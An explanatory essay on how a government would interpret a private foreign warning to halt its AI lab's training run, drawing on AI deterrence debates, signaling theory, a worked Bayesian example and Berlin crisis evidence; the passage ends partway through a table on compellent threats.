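# How a rival would interpret a private warning about its AI project

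## What a private warning about an AI project would be

A private warning about an AI project is a message in which one state privately tells another to slow or stop an effort to build advanced AI, and states or hints at what will follow if it refuses. Its effect depends on how the receiving state interprets it. The idea comes from a debate that began in 2025 over whether states can deter each other from building superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability at nearly all mental tasks. People in that debate have written a lot about sabotage but relatively little about the communication that might come before it.

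Suppose an envoy meets the national security adviser of a rival government. The envoy says that a company in the adviser's country has started training a new model at a site the envoy names. (Training is the long computation, spread over thousands of chips, in which a model acquires its abilities.) The company intends to let the finished model run its research without human direction. The envoy says that their government considers this a threat to its survival, and that it will do what it has to unless the training stops within a month. The envoy mentions a date from the company's internal schedule to show that this is not a guess. If the training stops, nothing further will happen, and the envoy's country will hold back its own comparable project.

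The envoy's government is the sender. The receiver is the adviser's government, or the company if the envoy goes there instead. "Lab" refers to the company, and also to public institutes doing the same work.

The envoy's message has a demand, a deadline, a threatened consequence, some evidence and a promise. A real warning might well leave some of these out, because each has a drawback for the sender. The demand has to describe an activity that the receiver can recognise and the sender can check. "Stop this training run" does that fairly well, unlike "stop building superintelligence". The deadline has to fall before the milestone that the sender fears, yet leave the receiver enough time to find out what its own lab is doing and stop it. The consequence can stay vague, which leaves the sender free to decide later how to respond, or to do nothing. Evidence makes the message harder to dismiss,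 but it also reveals to the receiver that something is leaking. The promise, which strategists call an assurance, matters because a government that expects an attack whether or not it complies has no reason to comply.

### Why a state might send one

The best-known case for threatening a rival's AI project is *Superintelligence Strategy*, which Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, published in March 2025 with Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, now Meta's chief AI officer. According to the paper, a rival that builds superintelligence could dominate everyone else if it keeps control of it, or bring disaster on everyone, itself included, if it loses control. Other states therefore have a motive to interfere before the project succeeds.

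Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that a state with sole access to superhuman AI scientists and engineers could design and field new weapons faster than anyone could respond, and might even undermine its rivals' nuclear deterrents. Promises of good behaviour would not help much. In their example, Russia would not be reassured by an American pledge to use superintelligence peacefully. Both fears come together in what they call a recursion, meaning fully autonomous AI research in which AI systems build their successors. A country that starts one first might leap far ahead just when human oversight is weakest.

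From this, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang conclude that states will threaten to sabotage any project that looks like a bid for dominance. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. The name echoes the Cold War's mutual assured destruction, but under MAIM a state disrupts the project before it succeeds, rather than retaliating after an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja compare such disruption to American action against Iran's nuclear programme.

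According to *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), some governments might accept a risk of nuclear war if they believed that a rival would use its lead in AI to end their sovereignty. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung are more doubtful in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026). Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and the three find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something that looks harmless. They think preventive action becomes much more likely if the rival's leading systems are visibly improving themselves at speed. If they are right, a private warning would most likely come from a state that thinks it has already seen this self-improvement begin and is therefore in a hurry.

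*Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence* (Delaney, December 2025) puts rough numbers on the argument, with the United States as the leader and China as the saboteur. Delaney estimates a chance of about 70% that China expects near-total disempowerment if the United States alone gets superintelligence. If China does expect this, he puts the chance that it acts forcefully enough to delay American AI by six months or more at about 60%. If both hold, he gives about 60% to the United States backing down rather than risking a world war. The chance of all three is therefore roughly 25% (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6). These are one analyst's guesses, and he notes that the steps influence each other, since China is less likely to act if it expects the United States to hit back hard.

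In Delaney's breakdown, a warning is an attempt to get the third step, the backing down, without the second. Barnett and Scher, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, allow that this could work. In one scenario in their *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), the threat of sabotage is enough to keep AI progress slow. The scenario stays stable only while states can see into one another's projects and could still disrupt them, which implies that security at the labs is strong enough to keep out criminals and terrorists but weak enough to let a rival government in.

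### Where a warning sits on the escalation ladder

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang rank the hostile steps open to a worried state by severity, in what strategists call an escalation ladder. In general terms the rungs are:

1. Espionage. Intelligence agencies find out what a project is doing and how far along it is.
2. Covert sabotage. The state quietly degrades the work, perhaps in ways that the lab puts down to ordinary faults.
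3. Overt sabotage. Cyberattacks openly disrupt the data centres or the services they rely on.
4. Strikes on data centres.
5. Wider hostilities, with threats or force against targets that have nothing to do with AI.

Delaney's version of the ladder goes up to the use of nuclear weapons, though he thinks each step is much less likely than the one below it.

A warning fits between espionage and covert sabotage, though it is not itself a rung on the escalation ladder. It has to come after espionage, because the sender cannot name a training run that it has not found. It makes most sense before covert sabotage, because that is the receiver's last chance to give way before any damage is done. But the sender loses the element of surprise, because a lab that has just heard a threat will start looking for intruders.

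The three authors want every major power to know that its rivals are ready to carry out sabotage, and to know that the others know it too. They do not say who should deliver a warning, at what stage of a project, or with how much proof. Hendrycks and Khoja go a little further. They want states to signal which situations would bring more severe sabotage, and to keep talking so that the thresholds become clearer over time. If talking fails, they say, a state can escalate early to signal that the project has crossed a line.

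That last suggestion works better for the upper rungs than for the lower ones. If the lab mistakes sabotage for a software bug, it has received no message. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that MAIM does not need attribution, because the risk of sabotage deters regardless of who carries it out. That may be true of a general fear of sabotage, but it is less convincing for a specific demand, because a lab can't comply with a demand it doesn't know about.

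There seems to be just as little planning on the receiving side, at least in the United States. *AI Security Priorities*, a research agenda from July 2026, reports that no American office is responsible for extending the country's existing deterrence frameworks to threats against AI, such as the theft of models or attacks on infrastructure. An American adviser who heard the envoy's message would therefore have no settled policy to follow.

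### Deterrence and compellence

Supporters of MAIM call it deterrence, but the envoy's message is slightly different. Thomas Schelling, the American economist who did much to found the modern theory of threats, explained the difference in *Arms and Influence* (1966). He separated deterrence, which threatens harm if someone starts something, from compellence, which threatens harm unless they stop or undo what they are already doing.

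A state that deters can say what it won't tolerate and then wait, for decades if necessary. The other side has to make the first move, and if it never does, nobody can tell whether it ever meant to. Compellence needs a deadline, because without one the receiver can always put off complying. If the deadline passes without compliance, the sender has to act or back down. Compliance is also harder to disguise than under deterrence, because the receiver visibly changes course after a threat.

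The envoy's warning would be compellence, because it asks a lab to abandon training that is already under way, with the chips bought and the staff at work. Deterrence would mean telling a government never to begin a recursion. Critics of MAIM noticed the coercion early. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (April 2025) describes the scheme as using threats "to coerce rivals", and Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND called the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the bid for total dominance is the coercive act and that the threat against it is self-defence. They may be right about the ethics, but it is still difficult to make someone stop.

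Rehman and his colleagues also argue that it is difficult to make a state halt its programme by threatening to wreck it, because the state would lose about as much by halting. If so, the threat gives the receiver little reason to stop unless the sender can credibly threaten something worse than the loss of the programme or offer something in return. The envoy's promise of matching restraint is such an offer. Delaney thinks that a China worried enough to attack American projects would probably also accept limits on its own.

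The two sides may disagree about which sort of threat the warning is. Delaney describes recursive self-improvement as "quite fuzzy and continuous", and a lab can hand over its research to AI gradually. The sender may think it is forbidding the next step, while the receiver thinks it is being told to stop something it has been doing for months.

Privacy helps with one of these problems. A government that gives in to a public ultimatum looks weak at home, but one that gives in to a private message can offer another reason. Delaney suggests that the United States could say it was slowing down because of its own safety worries. That explanation would not look strange in late 2026. On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company was postponing the main training of its next flagship model by at least six weeks to strengthen its safeguards, according to UA.News'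 *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). Nothing suggests that a foreign government influenced that decision, but a lab that stopped under threat could issue much the same statement.

### The situation in late 2026

When *Superintelligence Strategy* came out, recursive self-improvement was mostly a forecast. Since then laboratories have reported that AI does a growing share of their research, and The Straits Times' *Five ways the US and China clash over AI* (2026) describes systems that have begun to improve themselves with minimal human intervention. Chinese labs discuss the subject openly. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), a survey of Chinese statements, reports that Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training". In mid-November *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, warned that an intelligence explosion could threaten human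 survival, though it did not call for a slowdown. So the trigger for sabotage that writers name most often now overlaps with the ordinary plans of several companies. A nervous state therefore has more occasions to send a warning, and it is harder to say which of them would justify one.

Brief news searches up to 4 December 2026 found no report of one state privately telling another to halt a frontier AI project, but a warning that stayed private would not be in the news. Beijing has rejected public American calls for slower development, as Rao (2026) reported in *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development*. Washington and Beijing have also agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents, but it will probably handle accidents and attacks rather than demands to stop.

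The closest reported case is domestic. Business Standard's *Trump says he threatened AI executive with arrest over security concerns* reports that Donald Trump said in an interview with the American programme *60 Minutes* that his administration had telephoned the head of a large AI company who was reportedly "doing something bad with AI" and told him to expect jail the next morning. The call set a deadline and a clear consequence, and Trump said the executive "totally changed everything". The article names neither the executive nor the offence, and it includes no confirmation from anyone else. The case is also a poor guide to what a foreign government would achieve, because an American president can have an American executive arrested, and the executive knows it. The envoy's government has no such power over the lab, so the adviser has to judge whether it would use the means it does have.

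### Sorting the possible readings

Once the envoy has left, the adviser could conclude that the threat is a bluff or a trick to slow down a competitor, that spies have got into the lab, or that an attack is coming. The adviser could also decide to speed the project up. These five responses answer three different questions, so the adviser could reach more than one of them.

Some interpretations of the warning concern what the sender intends. If it is bluffing, it will do nothing when the deadline passes. If the warning is a ruse, the sender wants time to catch up and may not fear the project at all. If the warning is a prelude to sabotage or strikes, the adviser needs to know whether the sender will act only if the lab carries on, because stopping won't help if the sender has already made up its mind.

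Penetration, meaning a rival service's access to the project through people, devices or networks, concerns what the sender knows. A government may have an excellent source inside the lab and no intention of attacking, or it may be preparing to attack based on satellite photographs and guesswork. The date from the internal schedule is therefore strong evidence of access but much weaker evidence that the sender is willing to attack.

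Almost any of these beliefs could lead the rival to respond by speeding up. An adviser who thinks the threat is empty may see no reason to hold the lab back, and one who expects an attack may want the lab to finish before it happens.

Several of these can be true at once, and they affect each other. The adviser might decide that the lab has a spy, that the sender would never dare to strike, and that the lab should move the work somewhere less visible and finish it sooner. A colleague looking at the same leaked date could object that anyone who can read the lab's schedule might also be able to tamper with its training, which would make the threat much more believable than it sounded.

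## How a receiver works out what a warning means

The adviser cannot observe what the sender's government has decided, but can ask what sort of government would send such a warning. The three relevant sorts are a bluffer, which will not act; a conditional attacker, which will act only if the receiver ignores the warning; and a committed attacker, which will act whatever the receiver does. The adviser can learn something from the warning only if some of these are more likely to send it than others.

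### Why words alone may mean nothing

A message is cheap talk if sending it is as easy for an insincere sender as for a sincere one. The envoy's words come close to this, at least if they contain no secrets. A conditional attacker would happily fly an envoy out for an hour of conversation if that might get the lab to stop. So would a bluffer, which also wants the lab to stop and, if the adviser ignores the warning, can let the deadline pass and never mention the matter again. Both would use the same words in the same stern tone. The adviser can work this out, so the words alone should not change the adviser's mind.

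Schelling wrote that words are "not inherently credible when they emanate from an adversary" (quoted in Trager 2010, *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy*). Trager, a political scientist, thinks this is too pessimistic and explains why with the example of a job application. An applicant who claims long experience to get a better-paid post is hard to believe, because an inexperienced applicant would claim the same. But suppose the better-paid post is flying an aircraft and the worse-paid one is serving meals on it. An inexperienced applicant who lied might then have to fly the aircraft, so the claim is more believable even if nobody can check it.

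The applicant faces no penalty for the talking itself in either case. The cases differ in what happens to a liar when the employer believes the lie. A private warning about an AI project can be informative if a bluffing state has a similar reason to fear being believed.

### Paying to be believed

A sender can also make a warning believable by giving up something that a bluffer would not. *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon 1997) distinguishes two ways of doing this.

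A state sinks costs when it pays for something expensive before anyone knows how the dispute will end, for example by mobilising troops. The money is gone whether or not the state fights. A government that cares little about the dispute could afford to spend a small amount on a bluff, but would not spend more than it could gain, so only heavy spending is evidence that a government cares.

A state ties its hands when it arranges to suffer later if it backs down. The usual example is a leader who makes a public threat and whose voters will punish a retreat. Political scientists call this punishment an audience cost. A leader who carries out the threat never faces this punishment, so it deters only leaders who don't mean their threats.

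In Fearon's model, leaders can show resolve by tying their hands, which makes it harder to back down later, or by sinking costs, such as paying to mobilize troops. They never bluff with either method. They do better on average by tying their hands, although this brings a greater risk of war because a leader who has promised to fight cannot easily retreat if the other side stands firm.

Secrecy removes most of the hand-tying, because the sender's voters can't punish their leader for dropping a threat that only the adviser and a few colleagues heard. The sender could recover some of the effect by telling a few allies or senior legislators what it has threatened, so that someone whose opinion matters would notice if it backed down. It could also tell the adviser that it will publish the warning on a certain date. But both steps make the warning less private, which makes it harder for the receiver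 to give way quietly.

Secrecy weakens sunk-cost signals less, because only the receiver has to see them. The envoy's government could halt one of its own training runs before making the demand. It could also reveal a secret, as the envoy did by citing the date from the lab's internal schedule. Once the lab knows that the date leaked, it will change who can see the schedule, and the envoy's government may never read it again.

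Later work suggests that costly signals are less reliable than Fearon's model implies. Mobilising troops costs money whatever happens, but it also raises the chance of winning a war, which makes fighting more attractive. Slantchev (2005) modelled both effects in *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises* and found that states can still sometimes bluff. So if the adviser's satellites showed the sender preparing its missile forces, that would be evidence of intent but not proof.

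Quek's *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* adds two types of cost. Instalment costs fall due over time, after the state sends the signal. Reducible costs come at the start, but the state recovers some of them if it follows through. In Quek's experiments, all four types could make a signal more believable when the costs were high, and reducible costs could do so even when they were low. An AI example of a reducible cost might be a state paying to protect its own data centres against retaliation before it sends the envoy. Much of that money would be wasted unless a fight followed.

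### Why a private threat can still be informative

The political scientist Anne Sartori argues that governments avoid private bluffs because they want to keep a reputation for honesty. A government bargains with the same rivals about many things over many years. If a rival catches it bluffing, its later threats will count for less. On this view, keeping a bluff private doesn't prevent the damage, because the rival certain to notice it is the one the government will have to threaten next time. Governments therefore save their threats for disputes in which they are prepared to act.

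Sartori's argument relies on a long future of bargaining, but it may hold up better for superintelligence than this suggests. A government that expects a rival's AI to end its sovereignty within a few years has little reason to protect its reputation beyond that, but it is probably not bluffing. A government is more likely to bluff if it doubts the danger and mainly wants to hold back a competitor. Such a government expects ordinary diplomacy to continue, so it still has a reputation to lose.

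Scholars disagree about how much states care about each other's past behavior. Trager lists several critics of the idea that reputation matters, including Robert Jervis, who wrote two influential books on how governments interpret each other. Trager thinks the diplomatic record shows that reputation is important.

Shuhei Kurizaki makes a more modest case for private threats. As Trager summarises it in *Multi Dimensional Diplomacy*, states threaten in private to avoid arousing the public in the country they are threatening. In Kurizaki's model, a private threat doesn't make the receiver think the sender is more likely to act, though it doesn't reduce that belief to zero either. If this is right, speaking privately helps the envoy only by sparing the adviser's government a loss of face.

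Trager goes further and argues that private words can change what the receiver believes. In the autumn of 1876, Russia asked Germany what it would do if Russia went to war with Austria-Hungary. Germany replied very delicately, through diplomatic channels, that it could not guarantee its neutrality and that a lasting weakening of Austria would be against its interests. It moved no troops and made no public promise. Even so, Russia expected Germany to support Austria from then on, and one Russian diplomat later wrote that his government had dropped the idea of declaring war on Austria because of Bismarck's warning.

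Trager argues that Germany took a risk by answering as it did. An offended Russia might have allied with France, Germany's main enemy since their war six years earlier. If Germany had cared little about Austria, it would have given a friendlier answer. The Russians understood this, so they could learn something from a message that required no sacrifice to send.

Threatened states often do much more than refuse. After Kennedy and the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev threatened each other over Berlin in June 1961, Khrushchev approved most of a KGB plan to tie down American resources around the world, and Kennedy began to take the idea of a nuclear first strike more seriously. Trager also suggests that American threats in the 1950s may have influenced when China committed to building nuclear weapons. A state that threatens an AI project takes a similar risk, because the receiver might put the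 lab under military protection or increase its funding. A state that was bluffing would then be worse off than if it had said nothing.

A state that issues a warning as a bluff might come to mean it. Jervis pointed out in 1970 that when a state professes hostility, the reaction can give it real reasons for hostile acts it had not planned.

### How Trager's model works

In Trager's model the sender first decides whether to make a threat. The receiver then decides whether to comply and whether to prepare for a fight. Finally, each side decides whether to attack. Making a threat does the sender no direct harm, but a receiver that believes it and refuses to give way may arm, find allies and then go to war. States that care only a little about the dispute are unwilling to risk this, so the receiver can infer from a threat that the sender cares more than a little.

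In one of his numerical examples, the receiver initially thinks there is a 14% chance that the sender would fight over the issue. The sender thinks there is a 34% chance that the receiver would respond to a threat by preparing and going to war. This risk deters the less determined senders, so only 46% of possible senders make the threat, including all those who would fight. The receiver's estimate therefore rises to about 31% if it hears a threat and falls to zero if it doesn't.

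The chance that the receiver backs down rises from zero without a threat to 66% with one, even though the receiver still thinks the sender is probably bluffing.

In this model, threats stop being informative if the receiver can do nothing useful to prepare, because a bluffer then has nothing to fear and everyone threatens. The same happens if the receiver seems very likely to give in, because bluffing is then too tempting. The model also always has an outcome, which game theorists call babbling, in which the receiver ignores what senders say and senders therefore have no reason to choose their words carefully. Trager considers the informative outcome more plausible where it exists, but the mathematics does not rule out babbling. An adviser who treats all foreign threats as noise could be in a babbling outcome.

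When the receiver seems very likely to resist, a state that means to act may prefer to say nothing so that it can attack an unprepared target. Trager gives the example of Israel's 1981 strike on Iraq's Osirak reactor. He argues that if Israel had threatened to bomb the reactor, Iraq would most likely have mobilised its air defences rather than stop building.

As a result, when threats are informative but surprise attacks also happen, the most determined states attack without warning. Slightly less determined states make threats and carry them out. The next group bluffs, and the least determined states neither threaten nor attack. In one such case, the receiver initially puts the chance that the sender would fight at 14%. A threat raises that estimate to 49%, but silence lowers it only to 13%.

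Unlike the committed attackers described above, the silent attackers in this model would be satisfied with compliance if they expected to get it. Some of the resulting wars are avoidable, because the receiver would have given way if it had known the threat was serious. Trager finds that being able to communicate makes war less likely overall. In his example it lowers the probability of war from 14% to as little as 4%.

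If this reasoning carries over to AI, a warning is most believable when the lab could respond to it by, for example, moving the work or improving its security, because the sender is then making its own sabotage harder. But if the lab could protect itself completely within a month, a sender that was serious about sabotage would probably not send one.

The receiver may also learn from the size of the demand. In *How the scope of a demand conveys resolve*, Trager argues that a state takes a risk when it demands a large concession instead of a compromise, and would do so only if the larger concession mattered enough to it. An envoy who says "stop" may therefore show more determination than one who says "slow down", because the adviser is more likely to reject a demand to stop.

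### A worked example

The adviser can combine these ideas using Bayes's rule, the standard formula for updating a belief given new evidence. The numbers below are illustrative, because nobody has measured how often governments bluff about AI.

Suppose that before the envoy arrives, the adviser thinks there is a 60% chance the other government is a bluffer, a 30% chance it is a conditional attacker, and a 10% chance it is a committed attacker. These starting beliefs are called priors.

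Next, the adviser estimates how likely each type of rival would be to send a private warning that contains no secrets. The adviser gives a conditional attacker 60%, because it would rather have compliance than a fight and so has the most to gain from a warning. A bluffer gets 30%, because it is tempted to send one but worries about its reputation and about provoking the receiver. A committed attacker gets 10%, because a warning would remove the element of surprise.

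If 1,000 governments were in the sender's position, 600 would be bluffers, 300 conditional attackers and 100 committed attackers. Warnings would come from 180 of the bluffers (30%), 180 of the conditional attackers (60%) and 10 of the committed attackers (10%), for a total of 370. The adviser has received one of these 370 warnings, so the probability that it came from a bluffer is about 49% (180 out of 370). The probability is also about 49% for a conditional attacker, and about 3% for a committed attacker. These updated beliefs are called posteriors.

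Now suppose the warning also reveals a valuable secret. This deters every type of government somewhat, but bluffers most, because they would lose a good source for a threat they don't intend to carry out. Suppose the chances of sending such a warning are 5% for a bluffer, 40% for a conditional attacker and 5% for a committed attacker. The same 1,000 governments now produce 30, 120 and 5 warnings, or 155 in total. The posteriors are about 19% for a bluffer, 77% for a conditional attacker and 3% for a committed attacker.

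How far a warning shifts the odds depends on the ratio between the two senders' chances of sending it, not on the size of those chances. A conditional attacker is twice as likely as a bluffer to send the plain warning, so that warning doubles the odds that the sender is a conditional attacker rather than a bluffer, from 1:2 to 1:1. A conditional attacker is eight times as likely as a bluffer to send the warning with the secret, which raises the odds from 1:2 to 4:1. If both were equally likely to send a warning, as in pure cheap talk, the odds would not change.

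The adviser may care most about the chance that the sender will act if the lab carries on, which is the probability that the sender is either a conditional or a committed attacker. That chance starts at 40%, rises to 51% after the plain warning and reaches 81% after the warning with the secret.

The chance that the sender is a committed attacker, however, falls from 10% to about 3%. So the warning should make the adviser more worried that carrying on will bring an attack, and less worried that an attack would come even if the lab stopped. This result depends on the assumption that committed attackers rarely warn. A government that has already decided to attack might warn anyway, so that it can later tell its allies it tried diplomacy. If committed attackers sent the plain warning 60% of the time, the chance that the sender is one would rise from 10% to about 14%.

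Silence is also informative. Suppose plain warnings are the only kind. Of the 630 governments that send nothing, 420 are bluffers, 120 are conditional attackers and 90 are committed attackers. The chance that a silent government is a committed attacker is therefore 14%, which is higher than before. An adviser who knows that a rival is worried but never hears from it should be slightly more afraid of a surprise attack.

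The answer also depends heavily on the adviser's priors. The table compares the adviser above with a sceptical one and an alarmed one. All three agree on how likely each type of sender is to send each message. The figures are percentages for the bluffer, the conditional attacker and the committed attacker, in that order. Some rows do not add up to 100 because of rounding.

| Adviser | Before the warning | After a plain warning | After a warning that gives up a secret |
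|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 60 / 30 / 10 | 49 / 49 / 3 | 19 / 77 / 3 |
| Sceptical | 85 / 10 / 5 | 80 / 19 / 2 | 50 / 47 / 3 |
| Alarmed | 30 / 40 / 30 | 25 / 67 / 8 | 8 / 84 / 8 |

The plain warning hardly changes the sceptical adviser's mind, and he or she still puts the chance of a bluff at 80%. The secret lowers that to 50%, which leaves the adviser undecided. The alarmed adviser already thought an attack was likely before the envoy said anything.

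### What the White House went by during the Berlin crisis

Models show what a receiver could learn from a threat, but not what governments pay attention to in practice. *The Credibility of Public and Private Signals* (Katagiri and Min, 2018) examines this question in the Berlin crisis of 1958 to 1963. In November 1958 Khrushchev gave the United States, Britain and France six months to withdraw from West Berlin. This was compellence, like the envoy's warning, but the demand was public. Soviet officials also made many threats in private.

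Katagiri and Min collected more than 18,000 declassified documents. About 4,000 were State Department records, mostly telegrams, of what Soviet officials had told Americans privately. Nearly 11,000 were official public statements, translated by an American agency that monitored foreign broadcasts and press releases. The remaining 3,700 or so were internal White House papers, which showed how the Eisenhower and Kennedy administrations judged Soviet intentions.

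The two researchers split the documents into passages of 300 words. They coded about 1,900 passages by hand for willingness to use force over Berlin or, in the White House papers, for American concern about it. They then trained a statistical model on these passages to classify the rest. To measure actions, they searched *New York Times* coverage and found 91 hostile events. Most involved military convoys or transports being held up, but the list also included the building of the Berlin Wall and seven nuclear or missile tests.

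Finally, Katagiri and Min compared the number of threats and hostile events each week with the number of White House documents that expressed concern. Hostile events had the largest effect. A private threat from a senior Soviet official had roughly half as much, and public threats had no reliably detectable effect. The official's rank mattered a great deal. When they counted private statements from Soviet officials of every level, one hostile event had about eight times the effect of one statement. These figures come from an April 2018 working version, and the published article reports the same order of effects.

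The effects were small in absolute terms. In one version of the analysis, an extra private threat from a senior official eventually raised the number of White House documents expressing worry by 5 to 8% of the weekly average, compared with 12 to 15% for an extra hostile event. Katagiri and Min think this is partly because officials had so much else to read and discuss. Germany or Berlin came up explicitly in only 13 of 172 National Security Council meetings in this period.

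They explain the weakness of public threats in a similar way. A government's public statements have to serve several audiences at once, so they vary more and are harder to interpret. Their example is from October 1973, when the United States put its forces on high alert to show the Soviet Union that it was serious about the war in the Middle East. Many Soviet leaders concluded that Nixon was trying to distract Americans from Watergate, which shows that an expensive and visible signal can still fail if the receiver finds another explanation for it.

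This evidence bears on private warnings more directly than the models do, but it has limits. Katagiri and Min assume that a threat and a worried memo in the same week are connected, and they counted documents rather than measuring beliefs directly. They also studied one government in one dispute, which had gone on long enough that American officials could compare each new Soviet threat with many earlier ones. A first warning about an AI project would have no such history. Still, the results suggest that the envoy's rank matters, and that the adviser would take the warning more seriously if something hostile happened in the same week.

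### How different offices might interpret the same warning

So far the receiver has been a single adviser, but a real warning would pass through several offices. The political scientist Keren Yarhi-Milo argues that leaders and intelligence services use different indicators to judge an adversary's intentions, an idea she calls the "selective attention thesis". Leaders tend to rely on their own theories and on vivid information, such as their impressions from meeting the other side's leader. They may pay less attention to costly signals than Fearon's theory suggests. Intelligence services tend to rely on military capabilities, because they spend their time measuring them.

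In *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976), Jervis described how people tend to fit new information to what they already believe. This is reasonable up to a point, since Bayes's rule requires people to combine new evidence with their prior beliefs. It becomes a problem when those beliefs also change how they interpret the evidence.

In the worked example, an official who is sure that the sender is bluffing might suggest that the sender was about to lose the source of the secret anyway. On this view, a bluffer would be as willing to send the warning with the secret as without it, so the 5% becomes 30%. With the original priors, the chance of a bluff is then 59% instead of 19%, so the envoy's strongest evidence has barely moved the official from the starting figure of 60%.

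None of these scholars studied warnings about AI, so the following is inference from their work.

A counter-intelligence service, whose job is to catch foreign spies, would probably begin by asking who knew the date from the lab's schedule and which computers held it. This makes it the office best placed to judge how much the sender sacrificed by revealing the date. If only six people knew it, the sender has probably given up a source that took years to acquire, and few bluffers would do that. If the lab had emailed it to forty suppliers, a bluffer could have obtained it easily. But the service might treat the whole matter as a leak to investigate and pass the threat along as a minor detail.

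The military staff would be more likely to ask whether the sender could carry out the threat. They would look at its missiles and cyber units and check whether any had changed their routine. These checks are useful if the danger is a strike on a data centre, but less so against covert sabotage, which may need little visible preparation. Staff who see nothing unusual could wrongly conclude that the sender is bluffing. They could also mistake a bluff for a real threat, since a bluffer may have exactly the same weapons as a conditional attacker.

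A political leader might judge a warning largely by the people involved. A president who has met the sender's leader several times and found them cautious may dismiss the threat, whatever the intelligence services say about the leaked date. The leader is also likely to consider politics in the sender's country, as the Soviet leaders did in 1973. A warning that arrives just before a party congress or an election may seem meant to impress colleagues at home, though voters are unlikely to see a private message.

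The lab has the least experience of threats between states, but its staff know whether the envoy described the training run correctly. A technical mistake might convince them that the sender doesn't understand the project well enough to be dangerous. That would be a weak inference, because a government can misunderstand a project and still attack it. The lab's executives are used to competitors, so they may take the warning as an attempt to slow them down. Their money and careers also depend on the training run, which gives them a reason to prefer that interpretation.

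If the lab's executives started with the sceptical beliefs in the table and the military staff with the alarmed ones, then after the same warning and the same secret, the executives would put the chance of a bluff at 50% and the staff would put it at 8%. The two groups could agree on what the envoy said, and even on how much the sender gave up by revealing the secret, and still give the adviser very different advice.

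## Reading the warning as a bluff or a ruse

The lab's executives could suspect that the warning is a bluff, or that it is a ruse to slow the project for the sender's own gain. Either can be true without the other. A government may be terrified of a rival's AI and still not dare to attack it. Another may see no danger in the training run but sabotage it anyway to help its own companies. So an adviser who catches the envoy lying about motives still doesn't know whether the government would carry out its threat.

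### Who gains from a pause

Suppose the sender's best lab is a year behind. If the receiver stops work for six months and the sender doesn't, the gap shrinks to six months. The sender gains six months whether or not the training run is dangerous, so it has a reason to call the run dangerous either way. Because a frightened government and a merely competitive one would send much the same warning, the adviser should give less weight to the claim of danger.

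Costly signals are less help against suspicion of a ruse than against suspicion of a bluff. A sender that sacrifices a good source inside the lab shows that it badly wants the training to stop, but a state that only fears falling further behind might want that just as badly.

A sender that is ahead also has a motive, because it keeps its lead if both sides stop and extends it if only the receiver stops. It is therefore hard for any competitor to ask for a slowdown without looking self-interested. The envoy tries to answer this suspicion by offering to hold back a comparable project, but the offer is less convincing if that project was already struggling.

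### Why the threat might look empty

If the receiver has nuclear weapons, the adviser has an obvious reason to suspect a bluff. Delaney points out that nuclear-armed rivals have so far avoided major direct wars, and that China could reasonably expect fierce retaliation for an attack on American soil. AI infrastructure supports the wider economy and the armed forces, so Washington might see an attack on it as more aggressive than China intended. China also seems to have no long-range missile that the Americans would know was carrying a conventional warhead, so they might mistake a strike on a data centre for the start of a nuclear war. An American adviser could reasonably doubt that Chinese leaders would take that risk.

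There is also no precedent for bombing a great power's AI industry. The usual examples of preventive attack, such as Israel's strike on Osirak and the American action against Iran, were against countries without nuclear weapons. Delaney considers strikes on a rival's civilian AI projects far outside current norms. He adds that norms can change quickly, since mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in the 1930s.

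A threat of cyberattacks is more credible than a threat of missile strikes, because states already use cyberattacks against each other. A commenter on Delaney's review put the chance that China would use the lower rungs of the escalation ladder at about 95%, and the chance of direct strikes at about 20%. If those guesses are roughly right, the adviser could correctly dismiss a threat of missile strikes and the project could still lose its training run to hackers.

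The sender's past behaviour may also make its warning less credible. Delaney notes that China has issued many "final warnings" that came to little, and that Washington might wrongly conclude that the next one is a bluff too. A lab can make this problem worse by expanding in small steps, none of which is alarming enough to provoke a response. If the sender has tolerated the last five steps, its objection to the sixth is hard to take seriously. But a threat can work without a precise red line. Delaney gives the example of Russia, which doesn't know exactly what would make NATO countries shoot down one of its aircraft, but is still more cautious than it would be if they never did so.

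Delaney's estimates make a bluff plausible. The first two, 70% that China expects disempowerment and 60% that it then acts, multiply to 42%, close to the 40% chance of an attack that the adviser started with in the worked example. This figure describes China before any warning, and a government that sends an envoy is probably more worried than the figure implies. It also counts only attacks that delay American AI by at least six months, so a sender that set a lab back three months would count as inactive under Delaney's definition.

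Another commenter thought even the first 70% was too high, because senior Communist Party officials might find superintelligence too outlandish to risk a war over, and Chinese technology executives could assure them that China was only slightly behind. An American adviser who shared this view would doubt that Chinese leaders were frightened enough to act.

Delaney's answer to the problem of disbelief is that a sender could begin with cyberattacks and small acts of sabotage before resorting to missiles. These would show that it was serious and leave time to negotiate before anything worse happened. This is probably the best way to convince a receiver that has heard too many empty warnings, but the sender has to commit a hostile act, and risk retaliation, to prove what it had hoped to prove with a conversation. The lab also learns from each attack where its defences are weak. The commenter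 who gave the 95% estimate thinks that such defences might improve until China gave up on sabotage and sped up its own project instead. An adviser who already suspects a bluff may also decide that the first attack was small because the sender doesn't dare do more.

### How often military threats have worked

Nobody has statistics on threats against AI projects, but political scientists have counted military threats. *Militarized Compellent Threats, 1918–2001* (Sechser, 2011) lists 210 episodes in which one state demanded that another make a material change, such as leaving a territory or reversing a policy, and threatened force if it refused. The list includes threats that look insincere in hindsight, because the targets could not have been sure of that at the time. The targets complied in full in 87 cases, or 41%.

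| Threats in Sechser's data | Full compliance |
|---|---|
| All episodes | 87 of 210 (41%) |
| Sender had the larger military budget | 59 of 163 (36%) |
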